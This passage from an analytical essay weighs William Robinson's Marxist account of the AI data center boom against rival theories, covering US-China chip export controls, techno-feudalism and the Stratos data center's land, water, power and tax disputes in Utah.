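Robinson can reasonably answer that the surplus built up earlier. Real interest rates were very low for most of the 2010s, and many large companies held piles of cash. On this view, rates are rising because AI has absorbed the excess. The answer works only if the low rates came from a lack of profitable investments, and economists have other explanations, such as aging populations that save more. The hyperscalers' borrowing shows that they have run short of cash, but it doesn't settle whether there is a surplus, because the surplus in Robinson's theory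 belongs to capitalists as a whole, including the pension funds and banks that lend to the hyperscalers.

Timcke expects a crash or something like it, and Foster writes that the industry is counting on a government bailout if one comes. But a crash alone would prove little, because people who invest for expected demand can also misjudge it, as telecom companies did when they laid far too much cable in the late 1990s. What investors did with their money afterward would be more informative. If they moved it into factories, housing and other ordinary businesses and earned decent returns, the economy had good uses for the capital all along, and the boom was a mistake about one technology. If ordinary investment stayed weak, real interest rates sank again and money rushed into some new speculative asset, Robinson's account would look much more plausible.

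Sustained profits would most damage Timcke's argument that AI can't earn enough to support stable accumulation. They would be less of a problem for Foster's argument if they came from monopoly. The evidence for that would be a few firms keeping prices well above costs year after year while holding back new capacity. If prices kept falling and the companies made money because usage grew faster than prices fell, ordinary competition would be the better explanation.

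For Robinson, the source of the profits matters most. An AI company's revenue is mostly another company's expense, so the industry could prosper while profits elsewhere shrank. That wouldn't relieve overaccumulation, and might worsen it if customers paid for AI by laying off workers. But if both profits and wages rose across the economy, workers could buy more of what firms produce, and overaccumulation would ease. Such a boom would be strong evidence against the exhaustion of global capitalism that Robinson diagnoses in *Epochal Crisis*.

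If the equipment that companies bought in 2026 lasts about five years, an earlier test will come around 2031, when its owners have to replace it. The test will be whether they can pay for the replacements with what the equipment earned or have to borrow again.

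## Who gains: the idea of a transnational capitalist class

If the data centers make a profit, it will go to their owners. Robinson thinks the most powerful of these owners belong to a transnational capitalist class, an idea he has defended against other Marxists for more than twenty years. The essay's argument depends more on this idea than on overaccumulation, because without a common opponent, a fight in Michigan and a fight in Malaysia may have nothing in common except that both are about data centers.

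### Who belongs to it

Robinson's transnational capitalist class consists of people who own or manage capital that moves through many countries, so their profits depend more on the world economy than on any national one. In his view, the circuit M–C–M′ used to run mostly inside one country but now often crosses borders. The money for a data center in Johor might come from New York and Abu Dhabi, the chips from a Taiwanese factory using Californian designs, and the customers from Jakarta. Investors in that project want chips and money to cross borders freely, and they have no special stake in how well Malaysia or the United States does.

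A national ruling class does have such a stake. An American steelmaker who sells to American builders and lobbies for tariffs needs the American market and the American government. "Oligarchy" is a political term for a few people who use their wealth to control the state, wherever the wealth comes from. "The rich" refers only to how much people own. Someone who owns forty car dealerships in Texas is rich, and may be an oligarch in state politics, but in Robinson's terms he is a local capitalist. The head of a sovereign wealth fund, which invests a government's money, could have a much smaller fortune and still belong to the transnational class, because she directs capital around the world.

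In the essay, Robinson (2026) uses the terms transnational capitalist class, "billionaire tech oligarchs" and "new ruling class" almost interchangeably. His academic writing is more careful. In *The Pitfalls of Substituting Realist for Marxist Analysis in International Relations*, Robinson (2022) responds to David Chen, a critic who had accused him of imagining a harmonious global elite. He says the class is "heterogeneous" and that real unity within it is impossible. In his account, it is the dominant fraction of world capital, and its members compete with one another and with local, national and regional capitalists. They agree only on keeping the global economy open and suppressing challenges from below.

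This modest definition makes the class easier to believe in but harder to test, because almost any quarrel among capitalists is compatible with it. Robinson considers shared board members weak evidence and prefers foreign direct investment, cross-border mergers and foreign ownership of shares. He cites Peter Phillips's finding that 17 financial conglomerates managed $41.1 trillion in 2018 and were so heavily invested in one another that nobody could sort them by country. Robinson compares this sum with world GDP, which somewhat exaggerates its size, since GDP is a year's output and the $41.1 trillion is a stock of assets. The conglomerates also manage most of this money for other people, including workers such as schoolteachers.

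### Silicon Valley, Wall Street and the Pentagon

The essay's three-part bloc is easiest to see in Elon Musk. His company SpaceX launches military satellites and runs some of the world's largest AI data centers, and his car company, Tesla, has a factory in Shanghai. But most owners don't combine these interests as Musk does, so each link in the bloc needs its own evidence.

Data center ownership, like the borrowing for the buildout, closely links technology and finance. In October 2025 a group that included the asset manager BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, a Texas company, for about $40 billion. The sellers were funds run by Macquarie, an Australian firm. The deal is a strong example of the transnational capitalist class Robinson describes.

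Robinson overstates the role of Gulf money, though. He writes that a $40 billion fund made Saudi Arabia the world's largest investor in AI in 2024, but *The New York Times* reported in March of that year that the kingdom was planning such a fund, not that it had invested the money. He more accurately describes the $100 billion programs of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as announcements. Americans also still own most US shares. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2025 that foreigners held about 18%. The AI industry looks transnational in its supply chains and financing deals, but less so in the ownership of its biggest companies.

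Technology companies and the military have grown closer. *Le virage militaire de la tech*, a study from the French international relations institute Ifri, describes companies such as Google, Meta, Palantir and Anduril multiplying their contracts with the Pentagon. The study presents this as a return to Silicon Valley's military origins, which the industry's countercultural image tends to hide. It also describes a smaller European version of the trend around Mistral AI and the drone maker Quantum Systems. In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives, including men from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, as lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit called Detachment 201.

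In *IA et data centers*, Antoine Devillet (2026), who belongs to a French collective critical of data centers, goes further. He argues that AI companies have made themselves necessary to armies and security services, which makes investing in them less risky. The sums don't support him very well so far. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which it divided among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022, had a ceiling of $9 billion over several years, about 1% of what the four biggest hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026 alone. The protection may come later, if governments hesitate to let military suppliers go bankrupt, but the Pentagon cut off Anthropic while its own staff were relying on Claude.

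Robinson offers nothing on the remaining link, between Wall Street and the Pentagon. Large index funds own shares in weapons makers, but they also own shares in nearly every other listed company. The Pentagon is also hard to count as part of a bloc of capital, because it buys things but doesn't invest for profit. Robinson wrote in 2022 that state elites "form distinct strata" whose interests may differ from those of capitalists. The bloc makes more sense if "the Pentagon" is shorthand for military contractors.

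All three names are also American, which is awkward for a theory of a class without a country.

### Do police monitor data center critics?

Robinson writes of "growing evidence" that police departments and intelligence agencies are surveilling data center critics and "even preparing to criminalize" them. He names no department, document or case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had run an opinion column on data centers and police spying about two weeks earlier, but a column isn't a police record. The claim also covers several different activities. An officer who reads a public Facebook group before a crowded county hearing is monitoring critics in some sense, and so is one who joins the group under a false name, which most people would find far more alarming.

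Robinson's suspicion is reasonable because it has precedents. During the Standing Rock pipeline protests of 2016 and 2017, a private security firm working for the pipeline's developer passed intelligence about protesters to police, according to internal documents that *The Intercept* published. Oklahoma and then other states raised the penalties for trespassing on pipelines and other "critical infrastructure". A legislature could add data centers to such a law with a few words. To confirm his suspicion, Robinson would need an intelligence bulletin or internal emails showing surveillance, and a bill or a prosecution showing plans to criminalize critics. Even then, police interest in protesters would reveal little about who owns the data centers, since police also watch protesters who oppose purely local businesses.

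### The objection: capital still needs the American state

The best-known objection comes from the Canadian political economists Leo Panitch and Sam Gindin. In *The State and the Making of Global Capitalism*, a summary of their later book, Panitch complains that most economists treat globalization as markets spreading once states get out of the way. Panitch and Gindin think states built those markets, the United States above all. They call it an "informal empire" that still runs global capitalism, largely through other governments' cooperation rather than by ruling colonies.

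The AI chip trade illustrates this objection. Gulf funds have plenty of money, but they need US permission to buy the best chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each import the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips. Without that permission, much of the Gulf's data center plan would not have gone ahead.

Other Marxists, in the older tradition of Lenin, reject both accounts. Lenin explained the First World War by competition between nationally organized capitalists and the states behind them. Callinicos, a British Marxist, faults Panitch and Gindin for concluding that geopolitical competition is largely over. In *Global Capitalism and American Empire* (2004), Panitch and Gindin had argued that the classical theorists mistook one moment of rivalry for a permanent law of capitalism. Their argument was strong in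 2004, when China was mostly assembling goods for Western companies, but it looks weaker now.

Robinson claims that a "transnational state" is emerging, a network of national governments and international bodies that together serve global capital, but he has never claimed that states are disappearing. Paul Cammack attacked the concept in *Forget the Transnational State* (2007). Robinson answered him in *Global Capitalism, Social Science and Methods of Critique*, where he calls the transnational state an "analytical abstraction" and says that the system of nation-states seems to be a central condition of transnational capital's power. Separate states keep workers apart while capital moves between them. Robinson therefore agrees with Panitch and Gindin that capital needs states, but they disagree about whether it needs the American state in particular.

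### Chips, distillation and China

US–China rivalry is an obvious test of these theories. If the leading owners are transnational, they should dislike anything that splits the world market. If capital depends on the American state, Washington should be able to split the market despite their objections. If theorists who follow Lenin are right, American and Chinese companies should turn to their own governments for help against each other.

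American export controls on AI chips clearly show one state's power over a global company. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers, but in April 2025 the government restricted one of those too, the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. Nvidia couldn't avoid the rules by manufacturing abroad. Its chips were already made in Taiwan, and the rules cover foreign-made chips that rely on American technology.

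But the owners mostly behaved as Robinson would expect. The socialist magazine Tempest reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Musk favored free trade with China, while the trade adviser Peter Navarro and the populist Steve Bannon wanted a complete break. The government later gave way, at least partly, when Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

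Accounts differ on why it gave way. International Viewpoint's *Trump's strategy to reassert U.S. dominance* presents an earlier loosening of the controls as a retreat in response to Chinese resistance. Workers' Voice's *The political economy of U.S. empire at a crossroads* (2026) gives the reasoning of David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that companies such as Huawei have less reason to catch up if China can buy American chips. A third possible explanation is Huang's persuasion. The first explanation fits rivalry between states, the second fits American strategy, and the third fits the power of transnational capital. The decision alone can't show which is right, because selling the chips suited Nvidia in all three cases.

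The dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is more informative. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes a US official as saying the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. People familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

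Here the American state is defending American companies' property against Chinese competitors, which is close to what theorists who follow Lenin would predict. But Alibaba, which has been accused of copying, trades in New York as well as Hong Kong, so an American investment fund can own shares in both Alibaba and Alphabet. Robinson would be right about an investor like that, who may not care much which company wins, but the companies' managers clearly do care.

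The gap between China and the United States is wider in chips than in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers only one site in each country, so the national gap may be quite different. Still, a Chinese billionaire and an American one with the same amount of money can't buy the same data center, because they live under different governments.

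### Robinson's reply

Robinson answered an earlier form of this objection in 2022. He accepts that the United States and China are in conflict, but denies that "American" capital is fighting "Chinese" capital. American investors held $1.1 trillion in shares of Chinese companies in 2020, and financial integration had sped up during Trump's first term. He describes Washington's main demand as better terms for foreign investors in China, such as being allowed to own more than 49% of a company.

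Robinson traces the tension to a contradiction inside each state. A government has to attract investment, which in his view means low taxes, weak unions and low wages. It also has to persuade its population that it deserves to govern, but those same policies make people poorer and angrier. It can deflect that anger by blaming a foreign enemy, so politics can separate companies that would rather work together. He notes that US corporations hesitated to exchange board seats with Chinese firms they had invested in because they feared trouble with Trump, not because they were competing.

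This explains tariffs and campaign speeches quite well. It is a poor explanation of chip controls.

The semiconductor export controls make more sense as an attempt to keep military computing power from a rival than as a search for a scapegoat. Few voters know what an export license is, and a government looking for a scapegoat would choose something more visible.

Robinson also asks his critics for evidence that the leading sectors of world capital are still organized along national lines. There is now some in AI. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has barred or required notice of many American investments in Chinese AI and chip companies. The $1.1 trillion figure in his argument covers all industries and predates that rule, so in AI the cross-investment he relies on faces legal limits that it didn't face in 2020. He could fairly reply that a state imposed this separation on unwilling capitalists,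 but if states can do that in the industry he places at the center of the new ruling class, the nationality of capital matters a good deal more than his essay suggests.

Panitch and Gindin explain the Gulf better than they explain China, which has built a rival chip industry outside American supervision. The older theory of rivalry between states explains China better. Some of the owners now also speak of such a rivalry. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) reports on an essay that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wrote with the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen. They argue that control of chips, models, energy and finance lets Washington and Beijing set the terms of innovation elsewhere.

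### Digital imperialism, techno-feudalism and algorithmic capital

Nikos Smyrnaios, a researcher in Toulouse, puts rivalry between states at the center of his account. In *Au-delà du techno-féodalisme*, Smyrnaios (2026) proposes the term "digital imperialism" for the combination of monopoly, the merging of technology companies with the military, rivalry between powers such as the United States and China, growing political control by a few very rich people, and the platforms' hold over public debate. He treats imperialism as a permanent feature of capitalism that intensifies from time to time, whereas Lenin called it capitalism's highest stage.

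Much of this overlaps with Robinson's bloc. Smyrnaios adds the platforms, drawing on Herbert Schiller, who argued in the 1960s that the information and culture industries were the economic core of American power as well as its propaganda. A company that owns both a data center and a social network can influence what people hear about data centers. Robinson's essay does not account for this. The weakness of "digital imperialism" is that its five dimensions can cover nearly anything. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* warns that talk of empire can slip from analysis into polemic, especially when the writer has an oversimplified view of past empires.

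Smyrnaios developed his account in opposition to the techno-feudal thesis, whose best-known advocate is the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis. In ZNetwork's *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*, Varoufakis defines "cloud capital" as networked machines that "produce no commodities" but let their owners extract rent. Rent here means income from controlling something other people need, like a lord's income from land. On this view, a seller who gives Amazon a large cut of each sale to reach customers is more like a tenant than a business partner.

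*Beyond techno-feudalism* collects several objections to the techno-feudal thesis. One is that feudal lords took labor by force, whereas nobody is forced to use a search engine. Another is that it is odd to call a search unpaid work, since someone who looks up a train time wants to catch a train and the data she leaves behind is a by-product. Morozov is harsher in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, where he takes the popularity of "feudal-speak" as a sign of intellectual weakness on the left. The French economist Cédric Durand, who has his own version of the thesis, defends it in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025) against Morozov and against the worry that blaming techno-feudalism excuses capitalism.

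The thesis fits AI data centers badly, whatever its merits for online marketplaces. Data center owners sell computing by the hour or answers by the word, and they spend enormous sums competing to sell more, which a lord with a secure fief wouldn't need to do. The thesis would become more plausible if a few companies won, stopped building and lived off customers who couldn't leave.

Jonathan Durand Folco and Jonathan Martineau's *The Varieties of Algorithmic Capitalism*, published by Verso on 1 December 2026, uses world-systems analysis. Immanuel Wallerstein developed this approach in the 1970s, and it treats the world as one economy with a rich core, a poor periphery and many competing states. Durand Folco and Martineau contrast how state and capital fit together in China and the United States, and they cite Chinese models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's and Kimi K3, as a challenge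 to American dominance. Their framework allows for a single global economy without a single ruling class, while Robinson seems to treat the two as inseparable.

### Workers who own shares

A nurse with a retirement account probably owns a little of Microsoft and Nvidia. If the buildout makes those companies' shareholders richer, she gains too, but it would be strange to call her a member of the transnational capitalist class.

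Suppose a worker earns $70,000 a year and has $60,000 in an index fund, a quarter of it in companies that are building or supplying AI data centers. If those shares rise by 20%, she gains $3,000. If AI also holds her pay 5% below what it would have been, she loses $3,500 every year. A founder with $10 billion in the same shares gains $2 billion and has no wage to lose. The worker gains as an owner, but her interests still lie mainly with her pay.

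Traditional pensions, which promise a fixed monthly sum, work differently. When share prices rise, the employer or government that guarantees the pension benefits first, because it can pay less into the fund. Workers benefit mostly because their pensions become safer. The overall gains are also very unequal, since the richest tenth of US households own nearly 90% of the shares and mutual funds held by households, according to Federal Reserve data. That figure excludes workplace pensions, which spread ownership more widely, but not nearly enough to reverse the inequality.

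Control is even more concentrated than ownership. The nurse can't decide where Microsoft builds. Her fund manager usually votes the shares for her, and even the manager has limited influence at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. This supports Robinson's distinction between owning some capital and belonging to the class that directs it. But the distinction also means he can't use the trillions under management to measure what the ruling class owns, since part of that money belongs to people like her.

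### Users and falling prices

Users are a harder case for Robinson, because many of them gain without owning anything. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that could score 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about $3,000 per 10,000 questions. Less than 18 months later, that level of performance cost $4. This drop was unusually steep, since a 13-fold annual decline would have lowered the cost only to about $64.

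If a small clinic would have paid $3,000 and now pays $4, nearly all the benefit goes to the clinic. William Nordhaus found a similar pattern in 2004, when he estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001 and that consumers received most of the rest. His estimate depends on strong assumptions and averages over products as different as refrigerators and software, so AI could turn out differently. But if a bloc already had everyone in its power, one would not expect prices to fall rapidly.

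People's spending differs from the price of a fixed level of ability, though, because users tend to move to newer models, which may cost as much as the old ones did. A business may have to switch too if its competitors do.

It also matters who the user is. An employer that buys translation for almost nothing and the translator who used to do the work are both users. The translator can have a contract summarized for a fraction of a cent, but her clients can have it translated for about the same price, and her savings on software won't replace her lost fees. A resident of Johor may use a cheap chatbot every day and still breathe dust from the construction site.

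Marx would have added that when the things workers need become cheaper, employers may be able to pay them less without making them worse off, and keep the saving as profit. This happened to some extent with cheap grain in the nineteenth century. AI subscriptions are too small a part of most household budgets for this effect to matter much yet. It would matter more if AI made food or housing cheaper, and who gained would then depend on whether workers were strong enough to keep their wages from falling.

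## Land, water, electricity and minerals

AI companies can have shareholders and users anywhere, but a data center shares land, water and power lines with its neighbors. Robinson argues that the transnational capitalist class is turning to "more extreme forms of extractivist accumulation" as it seizes these resources. His case for calling a town's resistance a class struggle depends more on this claim than on anything he writes about Wall Street or the Pentagon.

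### Taking a resource and using a lot of it

Extractivism is profit-making that takes land, water, energy or minerals from a place whose people bear the harm and receive little of the benefit. The word comes from Latin American debates about mines and oil fields. The Uruguayan ecologist Eduardo Gudynas uses it more narrowly, for removing large volumes of raw material mainly for export. Applying the term to a data center stretches it somewhat, because the site sends out computing rather than raw material.

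The geographer David Harvey's idea of "accumulation by dispossession", from *The New Imperialism* (2003), explains why owners of capital would want to take resources in this way. Marx described how English landlords fenced off common land, which gave them pasture and left villagers with little to sell except their labor. He treated this mainly as part of capitalism's early history. Harvey argues that such dispossession never stopped, and his modern examples include the sale of public water companies and the eviction of peasants. He also connects it to overaccumulation, in which owners have more capital than they can invest profitably elsewhere. They can still earn a good return on assets they acquire for almost nothing.

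The class argument depends on dispossession, which heavy use alone doesn't establish. If a data center's wells lower the water table until the neighbors have to drill deeper at their own expense, it has taken something from them, even if it pumps half as much water as a brewery that pays the full cost of its use. So it matters who had the resource before, whether they agreed to give it up, and what they got for it.

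Neighbors can fare differently when a developer buys water. A rancher who sells a water right may get an excellent price, while the farmer downstream is paid nothing and has less water.

### The Stratos project in Utah

Robinson's largest American example is "a data center under construction" in Utah, which he doesn't name. It is the Stratos project, which Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from the television show *Shark Tank*, wants to build in the Hansel Valley, in Box Elder County near the Great Salt Lake. Construction had not started by 1 October, when KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* quoted Paul Palandjian, the chief executive of O'Leary Digital, as saying that the company was still "in pre-development".

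Robinson writes that the finished center will cover twice as much land as Manhattan. The original project area was about 40,000 acres, nearly three times the size of Manhattan, but most of it would have stayed open. Before the essay appeared, O'Leary agreed to halve the area and build on only about 10,000 acres, about two-thirds the size of Manhattan, according to KSL's *Kevin O'Leary agrees to dramatically cut Box Elder County data center project*. Brenna Williams, an opponent, called the concession "excellent performance art" because Palandjian had already put the campus at 10,000 to 13,000 acres. The developer is buying the land from private owners and plans to lease some of it back to ranchers for grazing, so the purchase is hard to describe as a land seizure.

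Robinson's claim about power is better supported. Axios' *3 things to know about Utah's massive proposed data center* (2026) puts the planned capacity at 9 gigawatts, while Utah as a whole uses 4 gigawatts on average. The latest plans call for 7.5 gigawatts, with only 1.5 in the first phase. A gas-fired plant on the same site would generate the power. Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University, estimated that 9 gigawatts of gas power would raise the state's greenhouse gas emissions by about half.

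The most detailed dispute is over water. In October the developer applied to convert a ranch's irrigation right into a year-round industrial supply. The project would divert up to 1,712 acre-feet a year and consume about 987 of them (roughly 320 million gallons). In KSL's *Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application*, Palandjian compares the 987 acre-feet to the needs of a golf course in southern Utah. He says this is less than the land consumes now, and that a pipeline will carry the rest closer to the lake.

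Utah's wildlife agency filed a formal protest, arguing that the application appears to enlarge the water right and could harm wildlife during an extreme drought. Environmental groups object that irrigation is seasonal while a data center runs all year, and that the water is connected to the lake and nearby wetlands.

The state had also led residents to expect the project to use much less water. The Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area* describes a sealed cooling loop with "no continuous water draw" and compares the campus's water needs to a large office complex's. The 987 acre-feet include the power plant's use, which may account for much of the difference, but the lake loses the water whether the plant or the data center uses it.

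The ecologist Ben Abbott doubts that even 987 acre-feet would be enough. He told KSL, in *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*, that the project would need to use water 10 to 100 times more efficiently than today's best facilities. If the plant ran constantly at 7.5 gigawatts, that amount would allow only about 5 gallons per megawatt-hour. Gas plants with cooling towers typically consume around 200, but air-cooled plants can use as little as two or three. So 987 acre-feet may be enough for the plant, but it would leave very little for anything else on the site. This is hard to judge from the application because KSL's summary and the engineering report it quotes describe different kinds of gas plant.

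Stratos would consume roughly a thousandth of the additional water the Great Salt Lake needed to recover, which Abbott and colleagues estimated in 2023 at about a million acre-feet a year. The wetlands near the site are more at risk than the lake as a whole.

#### Who approved it

Utah's Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body that promotes development with a military connection, approved the project area on 24 April. According to the Governor's Office, the undersecretary of the Air Force had asked MIDA to find sites for independent energy and computing. The military's involvement makes the project a local example of Robinson's bloc of technology, finance and the military, but he doesn't use it.

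MIDA cut its energy tax for the project from 6% to 0.5%. Its director, Paul Morris, told the board "It's a competition", and gave the same reason for rushing. Environmental and traffic studies were unfinished. The county commissioners delayed their vote by a week after one complained that they had been "brought in at the last hour", then approved the plan unanimously on 4 May. Utah Citizens' Counsel's *Power, Water, and Preemption* explains that MIDA projects don't have to follow county zoning. The land had no zoning anyway, and the commissioners thought an agreement would at least give them a "seat at the table".

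The Salt Lake Tribune's *Box Elder County wanted data center project money up front* (2026) describes emails the newspaper obtained, in which the county asked for $16.2 million in advance, mostly for emergency services, because it expected 4,000 to 5,000 construction workers. Morris, a state official, replied on the developer's behalf that the sum was "much larger" than expected and suggested spreading it over three years. The developer then asked to be repaid from the county's future revenue, but later dropped that demand. This is a good example of structural power, because a state agency bargained with a county on behalf of an investor it feared would go elsewhere.

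Opponents petitioned for a referendum and sued when the county rejected their petition. Three lawsuits were pending in October. Two of the three commissioners lost their Republican primaries in June, partly over Stratos. In December the outgoing commission banned large data centers from the county's unincorporated areas, but KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* reports that the ban doesn't affect Stratos.

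The state engineer had received more than 900 formal protests against the water application, each with a $15 filing fee, by the 1 December deadline. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026) reports that the decision could take 18 months and could then be challenged in court. The project also needs other permits, and construction may be years away.

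The land and water come from willing sellers, so most of what O'Leary is acquiring is better described as an ordinary purchase than as dispossession. Residents have a stronger complaint about how the decision was made. A state body they can't vote out approved the project, and the county refused to let them vote on the county's role in it.

### What the global figures cover

Robinson's figures for AI's annual needs by 2030, 9.3 trillion liters of water and 945 terawatt-hours of electricity, are projections for all data centers. The water figure comes from the United Nations University's water institute. In *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) expect AI to account for 40% of the electricity, or 378 terawatt-hours. That would still be about four times as much as AI used in 2025, when it accounted for around 20% of the 448 terawatt-hours data centers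 used.

Robinson is only partly to blame for the mix-up, because the UN's own press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), states above the text that "AI's water use" will match the needs of 1.3 billion people. The researchers also use a very modest figure for those needs, about 20 liters per person per day, which covers basic domestic use in Sub-Saharan Africa. An American uses around 300 liters a day at home, so the same water would supply roughly 85 million Americans.

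Most of this water is the footprint of producing the electricity, so hardly anyone living near a data center would see it. The researchers calculate that footprint from world averages, at about 10 liters per kilowatt-hour. Hydropower and crops grown for fuel probably raise the average a great deal. Aczel and colleagues put the water footprint of bioenergy at more than 30 times that of coal, and that of Brazil's hydropower-heavy grid at nearly three times the world average.

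At 10 liters per kilowatt-hour, Stratos would have a water footprint of over 500,000 acre-feet a year at full size, more than 500 times what its developer says it would consume. Most of the gap comes from applying a world average to a gas plant in a desert, though the developer's estimate may also be too low. Global totals are useful for comparing energy sources, but they are very little help in deciding whether one valley has enough water.

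### Planned data centers in drought areas

Robinson correctly states that 517 of 809 planned US data centers are in drought areas. The figure comes from a *Guardian* analysis that combined a list of projects from the research firm Cleanview with federal drought data. But drought means a place is drier than usual, so a wet county can be in drought and still have full reservoirs, while a desert with its normal rainfall is not in drought.

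The figure should also be compared with the share of the country in drought. If about two-thirds of the country was in drought that year, developers picking sites at random would have produced the same result. SOFX's *Majority of Planned U.S. AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that a similar share of existing data centers is in drought-affected areas, so companies don't seem to be moving toward drier areas.

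*As AI Data Centers Sprout, Water Worries Grow in Drought-Prone Regions* cites a more worrying figure. A Bloomberg analysis found more than 160 new AI data centers over three years in places where many users compete for scarce water, 70% more than in the previous three years. Some of that increase must reflect the growth of the industry as a whole.

### Are the warnings about water overstated?

Nationally, data centers use little water compared with farms. Water Education Foundation's *Majority of US's new AI datacenters to be built on drought-hit land* notes that developers often make this point. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, which is what American golf courses use in roughly twelve days. Tom's Hardware's *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones* cites a forecast from the water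 technology company Xylem and a research partner that data center cooling will account for 4% of the extra water AI requires by 2050, with power generation and chip factories taking the rest.

Some developers are also designing data centers to cope with water shortages. *New Mexico is in a historic drought* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Oracle and OpenAI planned a data center in the state with the drought in mind. It may use more electricity as a result, since air cooling usually does.

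Even if all of this is true, a particular town can still run short of water. Water is heavy and expensive to move, so a surplus in Ohio doesn't help a family in Arizona whose well is dry. Evaporative cooling also needs the most water on the hottest days, when gardens and crops do too. Google's data center in Mesa, Arizona, has a permit for 5.5 million cubic meters a year, about 4,500 acre-feet. That is a tiny share of the state's water but a lot for one customer of a city utility.

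Residents often can't check what a company tells them. Next 10 (2026), a California research group, found no public information about cooling systems or the type of water used for the vast majority of the data centers it mapped. Forecasts can also be badly wrong. Microsoft's complex in the Dutch town of Middenmeer used 84 million liters of water in 2021, at least four times the earlier estimates. People can't learn from a national average what will happen to their own wells. Much of the alarm might fade if companies published their meter readings, as O'Leary Digital has promised to do.

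### How data centers change household electricity bills

A new data center can lower its neighbors' electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power plants and lines, and its customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so everyone pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of demand. If the utility has spare capacity and its costs rise by $100 million, the average price falls to about 9.2 cents. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year saves around $83.

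But if the utility has to build a power plant and high-voltage lines that add $500 million a year to its costs, the average price rises to 12.5 cents, and the same household pays $250 more. Regulators can keep the neighbors' price at 10 cents by charging the data center for everything built to serve it.

Evidence from the recent past favors the industry. In a 2025 study of retail electricity prices, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024 generally had smaller price increases, mainly because the growth spread fixed costs over more sales. But companies prefer to build where power is cheap and plentiful, so the growth may not have caused all of the difference.

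PJM, the largest US grid operator, covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. It pays power plants to promise to be available, at a price set by auction. As spare capacity ran out, that price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion of the costs from three auctions, nearly half the total, to existing and expected data centers. Spread evenly over the region's 67 million people, that would be about $115 a person in each of the three years, although businesses pay much of it.

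Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities estimated in 2025 that data centers and cryptocurrency mining could raise the average cost of generating electricity by 8% nationally by 2030, and by more than 25% in parts of Virginia. This is consistent with the Berkeley study, which ended before the jump in PJM's prices reached customers. Data centers' share of electricity use also varies widely by state. Aldern (2026) reports in *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* that hyperscale data centers use 10% or more of the electricity sold in at least four states.

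Who pays for the new equipment matters most to the class argument. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), by Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, describes how utilities can shift the costs of serving technology companies onto other customers, partly through special contracts that regulators approve with little public scrutiny. Households can't switch to another company's power lines, and poorer ones spend a larger share of their income on electricity. Shifting costs onto them is a taking in Harvey's sense, and it is better evidence for Robinson than the amount of electricity data centers use. It is also easier to fix than he implies. In 2025 Ohio's regulators ordered new data centers served by the utility AEP to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less.

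Stratos would operate off the grid, and the Utah Governor's Office promises that the project won't raise bills. But its gas plant could burn more gas than the whole state does now, which might raise gas prices for other customers.

### Tax revenue, jobs and tax breaks

The Governor's Office expects Stratos to bring Box Elder County $30 million a year at first and as much as $108 million a year when complete. The larger figure is around $1,800 per resident in a county of about 60,000 people. The office also lists 2,000 permanent jobs for county residents. The water application lists 4,850 employees, but that number may be higher because engineers estimating demand for showers and toilets have reason to plan for full occupancy.

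Critics argue that the county could have received more. *A public-record briefing*, compiled by opponents, reports that the agreement returns 80% of the property tax on the computing campus and all of the tax on movable equipment, including the data center's expensive chips. MIDA's energy tax cut lowers the bill on each $1 billion of taxable energy from $60 million to $5 million. These tax breaks lose revenue only if O'Leary would have built at the full rate, and nobody outside his company knows whether he would have.

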